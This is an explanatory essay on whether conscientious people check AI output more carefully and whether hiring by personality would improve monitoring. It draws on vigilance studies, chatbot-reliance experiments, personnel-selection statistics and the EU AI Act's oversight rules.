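Most people checked either every answer or none. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited at least one website other than an AI tool for every question, 63 did so for no question, and 54 did so for some. Differences between people accounted for about 90% of the variation that the researchers' model left unexplained, by the usual formula for yes-or-no outcomes. People were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one, as one would expect when both look equally plausible.

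This consistency might reflect character, but it might also reflect people's circumstances that day, because the experiment took only about 20 minutes on average. Someone in a hurry might have decided at the start not to check anything, but might have checked everything a week later. The analysis included trust in chatbots and familiarity with them, but no personality traits. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other websites. However, participants rated their trust after answering the questions, so some may have trusted chatbots less because they had checked and found mistakes.

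The experiment also shows why researchers need to measure diligence and accuracy separately. Visiting more websites did not significantly improve people's chances of answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong. For the chatbot's wrong answers, the researchers had chosen the most common misleading answers in search results, so people who checked were likely to see the same mistake again. In the formula above, *k* was barely higher than *g*. Familiarity with AI and chatbots did help people answer correctly when the chatbot was wrong.

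Yazan and colleagues began with 231 people and excluded 32. They had good reasons, such as failed attention checks, but they also excluded people who had accepted all six of the chatbot's answers and finished in under five minutes. In an ordinary office, those would be some of the people whose checking most needs explaining. If the participants had taken a conscientiousness questionnaire, these exclusions might have made its correlation with checking too low.

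In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied a much larger group and measured ability as well as attitudes. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning problems, many with the option of consulting a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to get some problems right and others wrong. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got about 46% of answers right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. People who could consult it got 71% right when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong.

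People were more likely to adopt the chatbot's answers with little scrutiny if they trusted AI more, had lower fluid intelligence or had a lower "need for cognition", meaning they enjoyed effortful thinking less. Enjoying hard thinking isn't the same as being conscientious, since a dutiful reviewer may work through a tedious contract without enjoying it. The result for fluid intelligence is also ambiguous, because people who can solve a problem themselves will often see that the chatbot is wrong without setting out to check it.

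In another experiment, the researchers paid people for correct answers and told them after each problem whether they had been right. Wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered their accuracy. This weakens the idea that people accept AI errors only because they can't be bothered to check, although the payments may not have been large enough to make everyone try hard.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a study in which 77 people answered quiz questions, summarised articles and planned trips with a chatbot into which researchers had inserted plausible misinformation. People who relied on the chatbot less read the task carefully first and worked through the material in detail. Those who relied on it too much often skipped this step and copied whole paragraphs, and some of them hesitated over a false claim but accepted it anyway. Reading the task first and acting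 on doubts sound like conscientious habits, but we would also expect them from people who understood the subject better.

Even a diligent checker can miss errors when given the wrong material to read. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged whether an AI's answers were correct. When they had an explanation from a language model, they accepted more answers and were worse at detecting errors than when they had only the source document. A conscientious reviewer who studied the explanation closely might become more confident in a wrong answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* likewise found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when they could consult sources. Careful reading should be more useful in those cases because the reader has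 a chance to notice something wrong.

The task also makes a large difference. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the share of people who resolved a silent defect ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. The same people's overall success nearly doubled between the two rounds, which a stable trait can't explain. Each participant faced only two silent defects, too few to identify who was consistently good at finding them.

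### Planting errors in real work

To find out whether conscientious people check AI output more carefully, researchers would need to record checking for weeks in an ordinary job. The study by Faas and colleagues is a useful model. It followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and were unsure whether their feedback had any effect, and self-discipline ought to matter in those conditions. Eight people are far too few to test the effect of a trait, but a large employer could follow several hundred reviewers in much the same way.

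Researchers would also have to plant errors, because natural errors may be rare and, in ordinary work, researchers wouldn't know how many a reviewer had missed. Yazan and colleagues originally wanted to use questions that chatbots had answered badly, but found that newer models answered most of them correctly. Reviewers would need to know that some outputs contained planted errors, without knowing which, and someone would have to correct any errors the reviewers missed before the outputs reached users.

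Some of the errors should be easy to find for anyone who checks, such as a reference that doesn't exist or a figure that doesn't match the attached document, and others should require expertise. Conscientiousness ought to matter more for the first kind and knowledge more for the second. At the start, reviewers would take a full-length personality questionnaire and tests of reasoning, memory and subject knowledge.

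Software logs could record which sources reviewers opened, which tests they ran and how long they spent on each output. Logs would measure diligence much more precisely than a count of caught errors can, because every output is an opportunity to check but only a few are opportunities to catch something. Suppose each reviewer handles 60 outputs over 12 weeks, of which six contain planted errors. These figures assume that reviewers check half of the outputs on average and catch 70% of the errors, with standard deviations of 25 and 15 percentage points in their true rates:

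| | Share of outputs checked | Share of errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opportunities per reviewer | 60 | 6 |
| Reliability of the score | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Reviewers needed to detect an underlying correlation of 0.25 | about 145 | about 330 |

The last row assumes a personality questionnaire with a reliability of 0.9 and an 80% chance of a significant result. A study of 150 reviewers could therefore give a good estimate of how often conscientious people check, but leave it uncertain whether they catch more errors.

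If conscientious reviewers opened more sources in the twelfth week but caught no more of the errors that required expertise, they would need better training or more specialised colleagues.

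## Would choosing conscientious people improve monitoring?

Researchers disagree about whether employers should use personality tests to fill monitoring jobs. *Who should be searching?* suggests that a conscientiousness questionnaire could help airports hire better screeners, whereas Wohleber and colleagues advised against selecting drone operators by personality. Even if the correlation is too weak to predict how any one person will do, a cheap questionnaire may be worthwhile for an organisation that hires hundreds of people and would value a small average improvement.

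### What a correlation is worth to an employer

If trait and performance have a straight-line relationship, a person one standard deviation above average on the trait should perform *r* standard deviations above average. For a group of people, this gives:

expected gain = r × mean trait score of those chosen

Both the gain and the trait score are in standard deviations, and the gain is relative to choosing at random.

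Choosing airport screeners from the most conscientious fifth of people should lower their miss rate from 23% to 19%. On a bell curve, the top fifth average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. Conscientiousness and performance had a correlation of 0.25 among the screeners, so the chosen group should perform 0.25 × 1.40, or 0.35, standard deviations better. The screeners missed an average of 29.4 of the 128 targets, with a standard deviation of 14.9, so this improvement amounts to about 5.2 fewer misses. Because the correlation is uncertain, the reduction could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 8.5 targets.

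That would be a worthwhile improvement if the targets were bombs, but more than a third of the people chosen would still miss more targets than the average screener.

The gain also depends on how many applicants the employer can turn away. This table gives it in standard deviations for the screeners' correlation and for the pooled correlations of conscientiousness (0.19) and fluid intelligence (0.40) with monitoring:

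| People chosen | Mean score on the test | Gain at r = 0.19 | Gain at r = 0.25 | Gain at r = 0.40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top tenth | 1.75 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Top fifth | 1.40 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| All but the bottom tenth | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

If an employer used the questionnaire only to reject the least conscientious tenth of applicants, the people hired would detect less than one extra target in 128, assuming the correlation found among the screeners. An ability test predicts monitoring performance about twice as well as the questionnaire does if the questionnaire's correlation is 0.19. Choosing the top fifth of applicants on the ability test alone would improve performance by 0.56 standard deviations, and using both tests would raise that to about 0.62 if the two scores are unrelated.

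### Would the gain survive real hiring?

The calculation treats the screeners as if they were applicants, which they weren't. This matters because they rated their own conscientiousness highly, at 4.23 out of 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.55. The top fifth could therefore average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean only if every one of them scored 5, the highest the questionnaire allows. If they averaged 4.9 instead, the saving would be 4.5 targets rather than 5.2.

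High scores among current staff also leave less room for improvement. If the airport's applicants resembled the students who played *Airport Scanner*, who averaged 3.6 with a standard deviation of 0.65, the top fifth would average about 4.5. That is only 0.3 points above the current screeners' average. Each extra point on the questionnaire went with about 6.8 fewer misses, so recruits from the top fifth would miss about two fewer targets than current staff.

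A complication in the other direction is that the screeners may differ less in conscientiousness than applicants do, which would have weakened the correlation. Statisticians call this range restriction, and the standard correction for it is:

corrected r = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here U is the applicants' standard deviation divided by the staff's. With standard deviations of 0.65 and 0.55, U is 1.18, and the correction raises the correlation from 0.25 to 0.29. This modest correction may not be justified. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, argue that restriction is usually small in studies of current staff, because employers almost never used the test under study to hire them. They recommend making no correction unless researchers have a sound basis for estimating its size.

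Earlier reviews of hiring research ignored this problem. They took large corrections from studies of applicants and applied them to every study, although about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), the same team concluded that hiring tests predict performance considerably less well than researchers had thought. Some of the estimates changed a great deal:

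| Correlation with overall job performance | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31, later updated to 0.23 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.21 |

Conscientiousness predicts job performance almost as well as general mental ability does, according to the latest figures, but in monitoring experiments it predicts performance only about half as well as fluid intelligence. We would expect roughly this difference if ability matters most when people are trying their hardest and conscientiousness matters more over months of ordinary work. But overall job performance includes a lot that has nothing to do with monitoring, such as getting along with colleagues, so we can't conclude from these figures that conscientious staff catch more errors.

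The correlation for conscientiousness also varies widely between jobs, around the average of 0.21. Sackett and colleagues' estimates imply that it is below 0.02 in about one setting in ten. An employer would have to test its own staff to find out whether it was one of those settings.

Conscientiousness does have one clear advantage over ability as a basis for hiring, which is that Black and White applicants would pass at similar rates. In the US studies that Sackett and colleagues draw on, White people score on average 0.79 standard deviations higher than Black people on general ability tests, while Black people score 0.07 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness. If an employer set each pass mark so that 20% of White applicants passed, about 5% of Black applicants would pass the ability test and 22% would pass the conscientiousness questionnaire.

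### Applicants who describe themselves as careful

The screeners had no reason to exaggerate their conscientiousness, because they could review training materials instead of taking part, and their managers didn't know which they had chosen. Applicants for a screening job might exaggerate, because they can tell which answer the employer wants to a statement like "I pay attention to details."

*Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, a meta-analysis of 20 studies that tested the same people as applicants and in a lower-stakes setting, found that people tend to describe themselves more favourably as applicants. This makes selection less accurate when some people exaggerate more than others, because it can change how they rank. If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, at least until scores reached the top of the scale.

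Suppose a fifth of applicants exaggerate enough to raise their conscientiousness scores by one standard deviation, everyone else answers honestly, and the two groups are equally conscientious. If the employer hires the top-scoring fifth, nearly half of the recruits will be exaggerators. But the recruits' true conscientiousness will still average about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.40 if everyone had been honest, because many of the exaggerators would have scored fairly well anyway. The employer therefore loses about a tenth of the gain in conscientiousness. It would lose more if the exaggerators were less conscientious than other applicants, which seems likely of people who exaggerate to get a job.

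Loy, Christiansen and colleagues pooled many studies in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings* and found that personality tests consistently predicted performance better among employees than among job applicants. If the high stakes of hiring cut the screeners' correlation by a third, to 0.17, choosing the top fifth would save about 3.5 targets instead of 5.2.

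Some researchers dispute that faking always does harm. *Strategic Selves* (2026), a study of military selection, starts from the theory that people adjust how they present themselves to suit a goal, and that this can sometimes strengthen the link between scores and performance. An applicant who knows how a careful screener would answer may also know how to do the job carefully. A stronger link is more plausible in jobs where a supervisor is watching than on a night shift alone with a screen, because nobody is there to see whether the worker keeps up appearances.

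Employers can make faking harder by asking applicants to choose between statements that sound equally flattering, such as "I finish what I start" and "I get on with everyone". *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* (2025), a critical review, covers this and other methods, including warnings and tests presented as games. It concludes that faking reduces the tests' validity but leaves them with some useful predictive power. It also concludes that many of the methods have practical or statistical drawbacks.

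Another problem with the airport study is that screeners did the search task in their first session and the questionnaire in their fourth, as part of a project that ran from October 2011 to June 2013. An employer has the questionnaire results first and needs to use them to predict performance months or years later. Few studies of any job have tested real applicants and then followed them into the work.

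### Trying people out on the task

Instead of using a questionnaire, an employer could test people on a monitoring task. Norman Mackworth's early experiments suggested that this would work. People who detected 92% of signals in the first hour of a watch averaged 87% over the next three hours, while those who began at 70% detected less than half. Later researchers found that people who did better on one task also tended to do better on another if the tasks were similar and the signals were about equally hard to see.

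In *An Exploratory Investigation of Various Assessment Instruments*, Thackray and Touchstone (1980) compared short tests of this kind with personality scales. They worked for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which expected automation to make air traffic controllers watch more and do less. Forty-five volunteers with no experience of air traffic control took tests for about three hours in the morning. After lunch, they watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Each aircraft's altitude was printed beside it, and volunteers had to press a button when an aircraft rose above 55,000 feet or dropped below 15,000. This happened ten times every half hour.

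Almost half of the volunteers missed nothing, so the researchers measured how quickly people responded. They compared the ten people who slowed down most between the first and last half hour, by 8.1 seconds on average, with the ten at the other extreme, who became 2.6 seconds faster.

These groups differed on six of 28 measures. The researchers used a lenient significance threshold of 10%, so chance alone would produce about three differences. The fastest and slowest responders overall differed on only two of the 28 measures, which is no more than chance would produce.

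Even the six differences would be of limited use in hiring. Across all 45 volunteers, the six measures correlated with slowing down at only 0.14 to 0.27, ignoring sign. Two of them, heart rate variability during the watch and how monotonous people found it, couldn't be measured beforehand. A third, a taste for new experiences, was associated with less slowing down, but Thackray and Touchstone thought this was probably a fluke. That leaves impulsivity, growing inconsistency on a 40-minute reaction test, and a short search task.

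The scales closest to conscientiousness, which measured endurance, achievement and a liking for precision, didn't separate the groups. The people who slowed down most scored slightly higher on achievement. Impulsive people slowed down more (r = 0.23), which fits the idea that deliberation helps, but impulsivity made no difference to overall speed. With ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

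The search task was the most promising of the tests. In about seven minutes, volunteers viewed 40 slides for ten seconds each and tried to spot the eight on which a letter I replaced one of 112 letter Ts. People who missed more Is slowed down more on the radar task (a correlation of 0.27) and were slower overall (0.36). With a correlation of 0.36, choosing the top fifth of people on the search task would improve average overall speed on the radar task by 0.50 standard deviations. Thackray and Touchstone suggested adding a similar task to the tests for controllers, but only after trying it on working controllers.

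The 1980 study also included a test of persistence that doesn't depend on how people describe themselves. Volunteers put a dot inside each letter O on a page full of Os, for minutes at a time and for no purpose. In a 1960 study in which 54 men completed 32 hours of monitoring, this was the only test from a large set that still predicted performance when the researchers checked their results a second time. It also helped predict performance in W. L. Waag's 1971 study of 478 people, but it did not separate the groups in the 1980 study.

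Waag's study suggests that even a large collection of tests may predict monitoring performance poorly. He tried 67 predictors, and the 12 he combined had a multiple correlation of 0.40 with detections, which means they explained 16% of the variance. The people who did well tended to be persistent and to like order, which sounds like conscientiousness, but no single measure explained more than 4%. Picking the best 12 of 67 also inflates the 16% figure. If none of the 67 were related to performance, the best 12 would still have explained roughly 9% by chance.

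More recent trials of the task itself have predicted performance better. In Peltier and Becker's experiment, accuracy on common targets correlated at 0.67 with accuracy on rare ones. If that correlation held on the job, choosing the top fifth of applicants would raise average accuracy on rare targets by 0.94 standard deviations. But the students did both parts as versions of one search task, whereas a job lasts for years, and applicants will try much harder during a trial than on a normal workday. Brady and colleagues consider tests of monitoring promising for selection, but note that little research has directly linked them to performance with autonomous systems.

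### Changing the job instead

Several of the experiments described earlier measured how much performance changes with conditions. Set beside the estimated gain from hiring, the differences are large:

| | Better condition | Worse condition | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screeners' missed targets: top fifth for conscientiousness or average (estimate) | 19% | 23% | 4 points |
| Students' missed Ts: T on half of displays or on a tenth | 42% | 60% | 18 points |
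| Pilots' missed callouts: otherwise idle or busy | 18% | 58% | 40 points |
| Bad AI advice followed: no time pressure or timers on screen | 41% | 59% | 18 points |

The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, and the pilots' figure may exaggerate the effect of being busy because the busy moments were not randomly assigned. Still, an airline could plausibly improve monitoring more by giving the monitoring pilot fewer other duties than by hiring pilots who are more conscientious.

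Breaks and feedback on performance could also help, since both countered the vigilance decrement in Mackworth's experiments. Thackray and Touchstone's volunteers slowed down only in the second hour, so rotating them every hour might have prevented most of the slowing. Neither breaks nor feedback would help much with someone who stops watching in the first five minutes.

Planting test errors makes failures more common, and students missed far fewer Ts when Ts were common. But an employer couldn't put an error in half of all outputs, so the benefit would be smaller than 18 points. Some of the benefit may also come from people reporting anything suspicious more readily, which would mean more false alarms.

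Planted errors also show which reviewers are good at the job. Suppose reviewers' true detection rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and each reviewer has faced 20 planted errors, enough for a score with a reliability of about 0.71. The score then correlates at √0.71, or 0.84, with the true rate. Keeping only the higher-scoring half of reviewers on the task would raise the average detection rate by 0.84 × 0.80 × 15, or about ten points. Choosing half the reviewers by a questionnaire that correlated at 0.25 with the true rate would raise it by three points. Selecting on planted errors would also avoid relying on reviewers' descriptions of themselves, though the employer would need other work for the half it moved.

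A second checker could help most of all. If two screeners each miss 23% of targets and their misses are independent, both will miss only about 5% of targets. In practice their misses won't be independent, because some targets are hard for everyone and people may look less carefully when they know a colleague is looking too. Before the San Francisco crash, several pilots in the same cockpit failed to notice the falling airspeed. Adding a second checker also doubles the wage bill, unlike using a questionnaire to choose one.

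### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 is mainly about design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a system must be provided to users in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for faults, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the law calls automation bias.

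Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Neither article mentions personality, conscientiousness or any kind of psychological test.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a separate duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so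 organisations now only have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

When AI identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. An employer may prefer overseers who score high on a conscientiousness questionnaire, but it would still have to train them and give them the authority to switch the system off.
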